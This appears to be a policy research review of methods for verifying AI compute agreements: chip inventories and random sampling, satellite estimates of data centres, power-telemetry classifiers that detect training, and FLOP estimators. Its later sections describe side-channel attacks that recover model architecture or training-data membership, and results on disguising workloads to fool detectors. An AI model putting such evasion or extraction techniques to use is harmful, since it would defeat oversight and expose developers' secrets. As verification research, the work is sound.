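| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and record traces of their work | Inspectors may distrust the chip maker, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
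| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use indicate the total computing, and partial re-runs test the declared share | The re-runs probably need a separate computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations or false declarations | A violator may need few accomplices and choose loyal ones |
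| Interviews with staff | Answers may conflict with each other or with the declarations | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect information through people, computer networks and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The argument for combining the layers is that they would fail for different reasons. A flaw in a chip's security, for example, would not stop an engineer from reporting a secret training run. The layers that rely on people have confidentiality problems too, since an employee who reports a violation could also reveal a training method. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on what employees may disclose and what inspectors may ask them.

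### Totals or a trace of every workload

Researchers disagree about how detailed the evidence should be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use the hardware formula to calculate the total operations each customer used. They would report these totals twice a year to the US agency that administers export controls, or to accredited auditors, with billing and utilization records as support. Officials would learn how much computing a customer bought but not what the customer did with it.

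Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects such totals to be insufficient against a state that develops or deploys AI covertly. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He wants every workload to leave evidence that uniquely identifies it, down to each forward pass (a single run of an input through the model). The inspected party would keep the detailed records and give inspectors only hash commitments, short fingerprints that bind the party to its records without revealing them. Inspectors could later select fingerprints at random, and a sealed evaluation environment inside the facility would examine the matching records and release a limited result. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks readers whether it is "trying too much".

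He takes this position because one of the rules he has in mind would prohibit certain uses of approved models, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. A model may do the same number of operations to write propaganda as to write a school essay, so the total number of operations could not reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues partly agree. They consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, especially as developers use more inference to generate training data.

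The rules in the first table differ in how much an inspector must know about workloads. Evidence about workloads doesn't help enforce a cap on chips. Totals can also be enough to show compliance with a ceiling on training if a party's entire capacity is too small to exceed it. For example, 10,000 chips doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in 100 days, well under a ceiling of 10²⁶. A party with more capacity would have to show how it divided the chips' time among models, which requires a record of each model's training but not of each forward pass. To enforce a ban on training at a site, the inspector needs to know what share of computing went into training. The inspector needs more detail if the ban also covers generating data for training elsewhere.

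Totals can't show whether a data center is following the last two rules, because approved and unapproved models of the same size and design use about the same number of operations per token, as do tested and untested ones. The inspector needs evidence that ties particular workloads to particular models. Cankaya is right about these rules, and his design would not require inspectors to examine every workload. If an unapproved model handled one percent of the workloads and the check never missed it, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of its workloads. If the share were one in 10,000, the sample would have to be about 30,000 for the same chance.

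Cankaya also argues that detailed evidence would let inspectors check new rules without installing new hardware. An inspected party might see this as a drawback, because inspectors could use records kept for one rule to answer questions the party never agreed to answer. The party would also have to keep those records or be able to reproduce them, and they may include customers' questions and the models' answers. Some AI companies now promise certain customers not to retain such data. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the data for only a few days unless a discrepancy turns up, but that would conflict with Cankaya's plan to re-examine old records with better software.

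Detailed evidence also covers only the clusters where inspectors have installed equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to collect such evidence from network traffic. It addresses subgoals 1.A and 2.A but does not cover undeclared chips. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centers, whether the rule is a cap on chips, a ceiling on training, a requirement that only approved models run, or a ban on deploying untested models.

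## Counting chips and inspecting the data hall

The simplest thing an inspector can do at a known data center is count the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of what a visit might include. Inspectors would compare each chip's unique identifier with the declared inventory, confirm that the site uses only permitted models, check its total computing power against the agreed limit, and look for signs of tampering. The paper cites New START, the now expired nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, as one precedent. The treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, in which inspectors mostly counted and checked specific weapons.

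*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes much of the procedure for counting chips, which the 2024 list did not explain. The paper deals with American export controls, but most of its steps would also suit a treaty.

### Declaring the chips and checking the list

The inspected party first declares how many chips of each model it has at the site and hands over their serial numbers, a map of the racks and records of the chips' arrival. Inspectors then compare the declaration with sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have governments collect records of the previous few years' sales from chip makers and distributors. If a company bought 40,000 chips and declares 36,000, it has to explain what happened to the other 4,000.

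Sales records become less reliable after the first sale because many chips pass through distributors and small resellers around the world. American export filings show how many chips a customer has received in total, which may differ from how many it still has. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore proposes a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Rival states would find a shared registry harder to set up because each would depend on records from the other's companies. For example, American officials can demand Nvidia's sales records but would have to rely on Beijing for Huawei's.

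A full list of serial numbers reveals more than a total, because it could show a competitor which chips a company bought, roughly when, and through which supplier. The company could instead give inspectors a hash commitment for each entry and reveal only the entries the inspectors select. But then the inspectors couldn't check the whole list against the sales records, and someone both sides trust would have to do it for them.

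At the site, inspectors pick servers at random and check their serial numbers against the declared list. If they pick entries from the list and look for those servers, they can discover that declared chips are missing, which is the main concern in export control. Under a cap on chips, the main concern is extra chips, which would not be on the list, so inspectors also have to pick positions in the hall and check whether the servers there are listed. For areas that supposedly contain no chips, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests video cameras.

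### How many servers to check

Checking every server would take too long at the largest sites. In November 2026, *AI data centers updates*, a log of site estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, listed 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. At eight chips per server, that is 37,800 servers, and one inspector spending five minutes on each would need 3,150 hours.

A random sample can be much smaller. Let p be the share of servers that don't match the declaration and n the number that inspectors check. Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a correctly declared server, so the chance that all n do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

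P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the servers are misdeclared, inspectors who check 299 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per check, that would take about 25 hours. That number assumes a very large site. A smaller one needs somewhat fewer checks because inspectors don't draw the same server twice. In a hall of 1,000 servers with ten false entries, 258 checks are enough.

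Whether inspectors can accept missing a misdeclared share of less than 1 percent depends on the rule. At a site with 302,400 chips, 1 percent is 3,024 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, those chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. An error of that size could be acceptable under a cap of a million chips, but not under a ban on training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. To detect a misdeclared share of 0.1 percent with the same confidence, inspectors would need 2,995 checks.

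The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every false entry they check, but they may miss some. A 2026 American indictment accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of a smuggling scheme that included a faked inspection. If inspectors recognized only half of the false entries they checked, 299 checks would have a 78 percent chance of catching at least one, and inspectors would need 598 checks to get back to 95 percent.

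Serial numbers on labels are fairly weak evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors also test whether the equipment works and check the identity of the staff who guide them. A stronger method is to have a running chip answer a challenge using a secret key stored inside it. This takes longer, so inspectors might use it on only part of the sample.

### Between visits

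A count shows only what is at the site that day. To check for changes between visits, inspectors could put numbered seals on racks, as the IAEA does on containers of nuclear material, and look for broken ones at the next visit. But racks would need to be opened more often than those containers, because AI chips fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 302,400 chips would replace about 26 a week. The parties would need a procedure for breaking and replacing seals without calling in an inspector each time.

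Cameras could cover the doors instead of the racks and record equipment going in and out. This would show much less of the operator's technology, although it would also record the staff and every delivery. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests requiring sites to hold newly received chips for a minimum period before shipping them out, so that inspectors have time to see them. Wasil and colleagues also considered stationing inspectors at a site permanently, which the START I nuclear treaty allowed at certain facilities. A permanent presence would leave the fewest gaps, but the inspectors would learn a great deal about how the company works.

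Two methods don't require inspectors to enter the data hall. One is the random return request, in which officials name a few serial numbers and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this as highly effective at showing that exported chips are still in the right country. The method suits chips that the inspecting country's own companies designed. China would be much less willing to send a new Huawei chip to an American embassy, where engineers could study it.

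The other method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 200 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Nvidia is developing such a system, and an American bill requiring some form of location verification for exported AI chips passed a House committee in March 2026. The method reveals little besides location, but it works only once a chip is installed and connected. The inspected party also has to trust the software that answers the signals, which a company in the other country may have supplied.

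### What a count leaves open

An accurate inventory sets an upper limit on a site's computing but doesn't show what the chips did. The same 10,000 chips could have spent the year answering customers' questions or training a prohibited model. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that inspections would probably detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept activity logs.

Counting chips at declared sites cannot show that no undeclared sites exist. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where relying on facility inspections contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began to draw on a much wider range of information about each country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* even suggests visiting all aluminum smelters, which use enough electricity to run a large data center.

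### What visitors would see

An inspector who walks through a data hall to read serial numbers will also notice other things. Some of these are easy to protect by covering them, as in chemical inspections, by choosing the inspector's route, or by restricting photographs.

| What is visible | What a competitor or rival state could learn | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chips and server boards | How the designer arranged processors, memory and connections | A cover with an opening for the serial number |
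| Cooling equipment | How the operator removes heat from tightly packed chips | Covers over pipe fittings and displays; access from the other side of the rack |
| Brand names and part numbers | Who supplies the site, and perhaps which supplier it is about to drop | Tape over labels that inspectors don't need; no crates along the route |
| Rack density | How many chips the operator can power and cool in a given space | No photographs of whole racks; only site totals in the report |
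| Guards, locks and security cameras | How someone might break in | A fixed route from the entrance to the hall; no photographs on the way |

Rack density is the hardest item on the list to hide, because inspectors have to know how many servers are in a rack to check the map. They can leave it out of their report, but they will still remember it. The wiring between racks is visible too, and some rules would require inspectors to examine it.

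Random sampling also conflicts with a fixed route inside the hall. If the operator may keep inspectors out of certain aisles, the sample provides no evidence about the servers there, but visiting 299 random positions would take inspectors past most of a large hall. The operator could cover everything on the way except the selected servers, or bring each selected server to an inspection room, provided an inspector watches the removal.

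A remote walkthrough would expose less than a visit. An employee would carry a camera while an inspector elsewhere chose the route and the racks to open. In the centrifuge talks, an American team objected that the plant would control both the camera and the route. Here, the data center operator would control only the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* still rates remote walkthroughs as less effective than visits.

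The same paper proposes that inspectors upload photographs marked with time and location, along with screenshots of the inventory, to an American government database. That may be acceptable for an exporter's customer that wants to keep buying chips, but it would be a poor rule between rivals. A better rule is the one used at centrifuge plants, where reference photographs stay on site in a jointly sealed cabinet. For a chip count, close-ups of serial numbers would usually be enough.

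### What outsiders already know

The size of a large AI data center is often public before any inspector arrives. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 and Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The ranking also gives planned sizes, including 2,263 megawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin in 2028.

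These estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements. Most large AI data centers need so much cooling that some of the cooling equipment is outdoors, where analysts can count the units and their fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a statistical model converts these counts into power capacity. At a Google site in Omaha, analysts estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. They also once mistook the type of cooler on a Microsoft building and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

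To get from power to chips, they use:

number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead multiplier accounts for the rest of the server and the network, and is about 1.74 for one current Nvidia system. A 100-megawatt site with one-kilowatt chips would therefore have about 57,000 chips. This result is rough. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a site listed at 824 megawatts means a range of about 590 to 1,150 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures for the latest chips added at Abilene imply about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the two ends of the range differ by roughly 280,000 chips.

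Secrecy about construction doesn't hide much, even in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia building by building. The analysts used signs such as moving fans and parked cars to judge that three buildings were operating, and they estimated the site's capacity at 170 megawatts.

Satellite images can also expose false statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares a company's announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The company may have defined "steel structures" differently. Images taken during construction may also show where the rows of racks will go. Once the roof is on, ordinary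 satellite images can't show the chips or what they are doing, and small data centers in ordinary buildings are hard to recognize. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 percent.

An operator therefore gains little by hiding the overall size of a large site from inspectors. It has more reason to protect the exact mix of chips and the identity of the users, which outsiders often do not know. For example, Epoch AI had estimated that Huawei's site at Wuhu held 100,700 chips of one Huawei model. In November 2026 it corrected this to about 172,800 chips of four models, including 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The correction cut its estimate of the site's computing capacity by 45 percent but barely changed its estimate of the site's power, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Inspectors could settle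 which chips are there by physically counting them, but American officials would then also learn how far Huawei still relies on Nvidia.

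## Measuring training from power draw and hardware readings

The number of chips at a site limits how much computing it can do. Inspectors could measure electricity use to find out how much of that capacity the owner used, and whether it was used for training. Chips calculate by switching transistors on and off, and each switch uses a little energy that ends up as heat, so nobody can run a large computation without drawing power. The rise in power draw is easy to measure. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, found that an Nvidia H100 draws about 73 watts when idle and 696 watts under full load.

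Working out what the chip did with the power is harder. Some of the energy goes into arithmetic, some into moving numbers in and out of memory, and some leaks away even when the chip is idle. Baker and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to convert a power reading into a rate of computation. A chip's utilization can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software.

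### From the building meter to the chip

Inspectors could measure at several levels.

| Level | Equipment needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Building | A few ordinary electricity meters | The reading includes cooling, storage and everything else on the site |
| Server | A meter on the unit that supplies each server | The reading includes ordinary processors and network cards |
| Chip, outside sensor | A sensor between each chip and its power supply | Servers may need a new design, and a large site needs thousands of sensors |
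| Chip, built-in sensor | None, since software can read it | The owner controls that software |
| Individual steps of a computation | Profiling software | The software slows the chip severely |

A meter on the whole building is cheap and reveals little about any one customer, but inspectors have to estimate the power used by everything except the chips and subtract it, and each estimate adds error. Putting a separate sensor on every chip avoids most of this estimation but costs much more. The power sensor built into the chip is a compromise, with an error of about 5 percent either way.

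Vercellino and colleagues at an American government laboratory show how little a building's power meter can reveal about the kind of work inside. They measured the power draw of AI jobs ten times a second on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, then used the results to simulate a year at two data centers, one running only training and the other only inference. With every server busy, the training site drew about 73 percent of its rated power and the inference site 80 percent. On these figures, a reading of 73 percent could mean either that every server is training or that about 90 percent are running inference while the rest sit idle.

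The time of day doesn't help much either. Both simulated sites drew more power when people were awake, because people submit training jobs as well as questions, and power draw at both flattened out when demand was high. The simulation left out cooling, which would make a real meter's readings even harder to interpret.

A fast meter might do better at a site with one very large training run. The chips in such a run compute at the same time and then exchange results, so the whole site's power draw can rise and fall by megawatts. The simulation would not have shown this because it used one-minute steps and much smaller jobs.

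Training and inference look more distinct when power is measured closer to the chip. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, which is a form of training, power climbed for about three minutes and then fluctuated rapidly. Training an image model on 16 servers made their total power swing between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. A server running inference leveled off within seconds near 2.8 kilowatts. The image training peaked at a similar level, about 3 kilowatts per server, so the pattern of power use over time is more informative than the amount.

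### A classifier for training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could recognize training from such patterns. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: power, temperature, processor and memory activity, the amount of memory in use, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the connection to the rest of the server. Collecting them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip, and none of them contains weights, code or training data. (The readings can still give away some facts about a model.)

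The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200, a recent data center chip. Of these, 867 were of training runs and 352 were of inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The experiments took about 117 chip-hours.

The software divides each recording into 30-second windows. For each window it calculates 166 features, such as the average power, how much the power varies, and whether it rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then labels the window as training or something else. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees and tested the forest on recordings they had not used to build it.

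The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of the windows correctly. It detected 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well as 30-second ones.

Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether a simpler test would be enough to identify training. They compared how much arithmetic various jobs perform for each byte they fetch from memory, a ratio that is often high in training. Of 286 configurations that involved no training, 101 fell within the training range, so an inspector using this ratio alone would wrongly suspect about a third of them.

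One physical argument for expecting training to remain detectable is that it takes roughly three times as much energy per token as inference, because of the extra operations needed to correct the weights. But this helps inspectors only if they know the number of tokens. From the energy alone, a chip that trained on a million tokens could look like one that processed three million for customers. The classifier's good results come from the pattern of the readings, and no comparable physical law guarantees that the pattern will stay the same as software changes.

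The classifier's accuracy on new hardware depends on which chips it was built from. When Rahman and Tajdari built it from recordings on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was close to 100 percent every time. When they built it from a single consumer chip and tested it on data center chips, accuracy often fell below 50 percent, no better than guessing. Inspectors would therefore need sample recordings from a good range of data center chips.

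The excellent result on the ninth chip may be partly due to familiar workloads, since many of them ran on several chip models. In a separate test with no attempt at disguise, Rahman and Tajdari left out one workload at a time, and accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6 percent. They tested only Nvidia chips, but an agreement with China would also have to cover Huawei's, which would require new recordings.

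Deliberate disguise lowered the accuracy, at worst to 43 percent for a type of disguise missing from the examples used to build the classifier.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A ceiling on training requires a number of operations, and the classifier gives only a label. In principle, inspectors can calculate the number from power. Baker and colleagues describe the relationship as an integral over time:

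operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second completes about 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. A run of 10²⁶ operations on such chips would therefore use about 49 gigawatt-hours.

The number of operations per joule is hard to estimate because it changes with the job, the number format, the clock speed and the temperature. A chip could use the same energy for training as for inference but perform a different number of operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might get a short list of possibilities from the readings, and that the owner could then show which one was true.

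Another problem is that a chip may repeat a calculation during training because that is faster than fetching the stored result. The repeated operations use energy, but rules usually don't count them toward the size of the run. An inspector who treated every operation as new would overestimate the size of an honest developer's run.

In 2026, a researcher built a working estimator on a machine with two Nvidia V100s, a chip several generations old. It starts with the energy the chips used above their idle level and subtracts everything that did not go into arithmetic:

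operations = (E − a × M − b × L − c × t) ÷ e

Here E is the energy above idle, M is the amount of data moved in and out of memory, L is the amount moved over the link between the two chips, and t is the duration. The constants a and b are the energy needed to move a terabyte through memory and over the link, respectively, c is the fixed extra power that any job draws, and e is the energy needed for one operation.

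As a made-up example, suppose a job uses 60,000 joules above idle. If memory traffic accounts for 5,000 of them, the link for 1,000 and the fixed overhead for 10,000, that leaves 44,000 joules for arithmetic. At 4 joules per trillion operations, the job performed about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations.

The researcher calibrated the formula's constants on jobs of known size. These jobs trained language models of many shapes on random tokens, while software counted the operations exactly. Of 91 configurations, 88 kept the chips busy enough to resemble serious training. The researcher ran each of these ten times, then calibrated the formula on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest, repeating the calibration and test for 200 random splits.

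| Estimator | Readings used | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Power, memory traffic and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Linear formula | Power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | All three | 10.4% |

The linear formula did better without the readings of memory and link traffic. Even the neural network, which used those readings as well as power, improved on power alone by only 2.5 percentage points. Inspectors could therefore leave out memory and link traffic to help protect confidentiality, and lose little accuracy. Power is also the only one of the three that inspectors can measure with an ordinary meter outside the chip.

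A median error of 12.9 percent means half of the estimates were off by more than that, so a compliant run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations could easily appear to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁶. The parties could set the alarm somewhat above the ceiling to protect honest developers, but then some violations would go unnoticed. Workloads designed to mislead the estimator raised the median error to about 25 percent.

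The estimator also treats every job as training, because it was calibrated only on training jobs. An inspector would first need a classifier to identify the training jobs, and any classification errors would carry over into the total.

### Reading more detail with Wave

Modern chips also have counters that can record what happens in each small step of a computation, such as how many bytes one matrix multiplication loads from memory. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters during inference to check whether a model's claimed size is possible. This works because the amount of arithmetic in each step depends on the model's width, and the number of steps depends on how many layers it has.

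The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, contains recordings from three Nvidia chips, including the H100. The software was tested on whether it could detect false claims about a model's size, which were 25 percent above or below the true size. A check like this could help enforce a rule that only approved models may run, because it would detect an unapproved model of a very different size. It could not distinguish two models of the same design and size.

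Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's accuracy at 87 to 93 percent, but the tasks differ, so this is not directly comparable with their own result. They also report that collecting the counters adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a job that normally takes one hour would take 13 to 54 hours. If 100,000 chips had to run this way all the time, they would do the work of about 1,900 to 7,700 chips running normally.

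Inspectors could instead profile a small sample. If they recorded one-thousandth of the work, the total running time would rise by only 1.2 to 5.3 percent. That might be tolerable in inference, where a customer would occasionally wait slightly longer for an answer. But in a large training run, the chips wait for one another, so slowing a few could hold up all the rest. Profiling could also reveal the model's size, which its developer may want to keep secret.

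### Protecting the readings

All of these methods fail if the owner can change the readings before the inspector sees them. This is less of a risk for a cloud company monitoring its customers, because the customers don't control the computer that collects the readings, but under a treaty the inspected party may own that computer.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their classifier would need in that case:

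- The monitoring program has to read the chip's sensors in a way the owner can't interfere with.
- The chip has to sign the readings with a built-in key, so that nobody can replace them with others on the way to the inspector.
- Inspectors need proof that the monitoring program itself is the agreed version.

Most of this would have to be part of the chip or its built-in software. The 98.2 percent figure assumes that such protection exists. Monfared and colleagues look for signals that remain useful when inspectors can trust neither the computer nor the chip. Rahman and Tajdari describe that work as complementary.

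An outside meter can partly check a chip's own power readings. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's readings with those of a household smart plug. In ordinary use, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the chip reported, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the machine. Individual readings typically differed from this pattern by 38 watts. At a data center, inspectors could add up the reported power of all the chips in a rack and compare the total with a meter on the rack's supply.

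That meter would need protection too, but it is much simpler than a chip. Baker and colleagues propose sealing the meters so that tampering leaves visible marks, and having inspectors examine the stored readings on site while the owner watches. The owner could also take apart a random sample of meters to look for hidden functions.

### What false alarms would cost

If a data center had 10,000 servers, none of them training anything, and the classifier checked each one once, its false-positive rate of 3.06 percent would lead it to flag 306 of them. That rate applies to a single 30-second window, and a day has 2,880 of those.

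Repeating the measurement would probably not solve the problem, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A server is usually mistaken for one that is training because of the job it is running, and 30 seconds later it is still running that job. In the worst case, the same 306 servers would raise the alarm all day. If the errors were independent, an inspector could require three alarms in a row. The chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 0.003 percent, so the inspector would expect less than one such case among the 10,000 servers. Real training would still trigger three in a row about 97 percent of the time.

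An alarm would not be strong evidence of a violation either. If 100 of the 10,000 servers were training in secret, the classifier would flag about 99 of them along with 303 that were not, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. Alarms look more reliable in the experiments because more than half of the recordings were of training.

To clear a wrongly flagged server, the operator has to show the inspector more evidence, such as the job record, the customer's name, or the workload itself so that someone can rerun it. Each of these reveals more than the original reading did, and the operator would have to provide it hundreds of times for work that broke no rule. A coarse measurement that raises many false alarms can therefore expose more secrets than a detailed one that raises few.

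*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed technical check could result from cheating, a random hardware fault or a mistake by the checking software. An operator who is hiding something can always blame the software, and because false alarms are so common, that explanation would often be reasonable.

The classifier produces a probability of training for each window, so the parties could reduce the number of alarms by raising the probability threshold at which inspectors act. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to set the threshold low and accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to set it high to avoid bothering its customers. An inspected party would presumably also want it high. Since the threshold determines how often inspectors may ask for more, it would have to be part of the agreement.

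Inspectors could also ignore individual alarms and count the total for the whole site. If errors on different servers were independent, a site with 10,000 servers and no secret training would almost always produce between 255 and 357 alarms. Secret training on 100 servers would add about 96, probably pushing the total above that range. Inspectors would need to see only the total, which reveals nothing about any particular customer. But this works only if the false-positive rate is stable. If a new kind of customer software raised it from 3 to 5 percent, the site would have about 200 more alarms even without secret training.

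### From eight chips to 100,000

Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight chips at once, all in the same machine, and the estimator experiments used two. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 eight-chip servers, and a large training run may occupy all of them for months. The experiments show that ordinary readings contain useful information about the work a chip is doing, but it is much less clear how accurate either method would be on a cluster that large.

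Scale may make detection easier. Inspectors looking for a large violation don't need to recognize training on every chip, because thousands of chips would have to look suspicious at once for weeks. Chips in larger runs also communicate more, which leaves its own pattern in the readings. In the experiments that spread training over several chips, the classifier recognized at least 99.6 percent of it, even when Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise it. They expect this advantage to continue in larger clusters, where servers exchange data over different and slower links, but they have not tested this.

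The false-positive rate is a bigger concern. As Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge, the inference recordings did not include a server answering many users at once, although this is the main business of many AI data centers. These experiments therefore can't establish whether such servers would trigger false alarms 0.3, 3 or 15 percent of the time. Training methods in which the model spends most of its time generating text would make classification even harder.

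Adding more chips may not reduce the estimator's error, because the error depends partly on the shape of the model, and all the chips in a large training run work on the same model. If the formula underestimates one chip by 13 percent because of the model's shape, it will underestimate the others by about the same amount. If each chip's error were independent, the errors would largely cancel out, and the total for 100,000 chips would be very accurate.

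Public data isn't yet enough to answer these questions. *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), which Vercellino and colleagues released with their measurements, is available to anyone building a better classifier, but its recordings come from the same few servers. The largest operators have the data researchers need but rarely release it, because they consider their power use commercially sensitive. Two governments could each ask a company in their country to let inspectors measure a large training run whose size the company has already disclosed, and then an ordinary week of customer traffic.

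## What power draw and hardware readings reveal about a model

Rahman and Tajdari call the nine readings their training classifier uses "privacy-preserving", because software can collect them without accessing the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as the width of a layer or the number of tokens a model processes before each weight update. The label is accurate for the collection, but someone who has the readings may still be able to work out secrets the software never accessed.

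A side channel is a physical or timing effect that reveals part of a computation. Side-channel experiments on neural networks have tried to recover a model's architecture (the number, kind and order of its layers), hyperparameters, training data and weights. Architecture has leaked most easily, in one case through the same built-in sensors that a treaty monitor might use. Weights have also leaked, but from small chips and with a probe placed at the chip.

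### Architecture and hyperparameters

The current in a GPU's power cable changes with each operation, and the magnetic field around the cable changes with it. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a three-dollar sensor within a few millimeters of the cable and recorded the field 47,000 times a second while the GPU ran a trained network. Each kind of operation produced a recognizable pattern, and the signal dropped sharply before the next operation began.

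The researchers trained software on recordings of 500 networks and tested it on 64 others, getting the exact sequence of operations right for 40 of them. The software also estimated each layer's hyperparameters with 96 to 97 percent accuracy. When the team rebuilt seven well-known image networks from their magnetic signals and trained them from scratch, the copies classified images about as well as the originals. The sensor did not capture the weights, so a thief would still need training data and computing power.

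This attack requires recordings from a similar GPU. With recordings from five of six GPUs, accuracy on the sixth ranged from 61 to 94 percent. The attack also requires a sensor right beside the cable, which a treaty could forbid.

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) considers a cloud customer who rents part of an Nvidia A40, a data center GPU, while somebody else's model runs on another part. The customer can read the whole chip's power draw and temperature without extra equipment or special permission. The researchers recorded both readings seven times a second for two minutes, and repeated this 100 times for each model.

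They first tested their software on nine models they had built themselves, all transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The software always identified the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate tokens to one another, and it got the number of layers right at least 96 percent of the time. For eight public language models, it identified the model's family 89 percent of the time on average, and running other programs on the same chip made little difference.

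These results probably overstate the danger to a secret model. The software only had to choose from a short list of models, and it had already been given recordings of each one. The largest public models on the list had about three billion weights and ran on one chip, while the biggest current models need many. But the models differed in how much power they drew as well as in the pattern, so one reading a second might be enough to tell some of them apart, though Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test that.

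Nvidia told the researchers that users should disable telemetry in more sensitive settings, such as confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a customer's work from the owner of the machine. An operator who followed this advice would deprive inspectors of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs.

### Training data and weights

Evidence that a company trained a model on a particular book or medical record could be useful in a lawsuit. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for such evidence on recent Intel server processors. These processors have a matrix multiplication unit that powers down in stages when idle, and waking it can take up to 20,000 clock cycles, or about ten microseconds. A spy's program on the same processor core can time the unit's response to learn whether a model has just used it.

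Some models stop partway through their layers when their confidence in an answer is high enough, and confidence tends to be higher for examples from the training data. If the unit enters sleep mode early, the example was probably in that data. On a language model with 24 layers, this test was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The researchers also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to only some of its subnetworks, and reported that they could always tell which expert it had used. They also report a precision of 89 percent, which is inconsistent with perfect accuracy unless the two figures come from different tests. Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues say in the *GateBleed* slides that the training set contained only 784 English sentences. A large model trained on trillions of tokens may reveal much less about any one example.

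This attack requires the spy's program to share a core with the model, so a power meter couldn't carry it out. An inspector's monitoring program might share a core with the model, which is a good reason to prefer meters outside the computer. The server maker Lenovo released an update that removed the slowest stages, but according to the slides, the attacks on AI models still work. Powering off the unit whenever the core switches programs would stop the attacks but increase power consumption by 2 to 12 percent.

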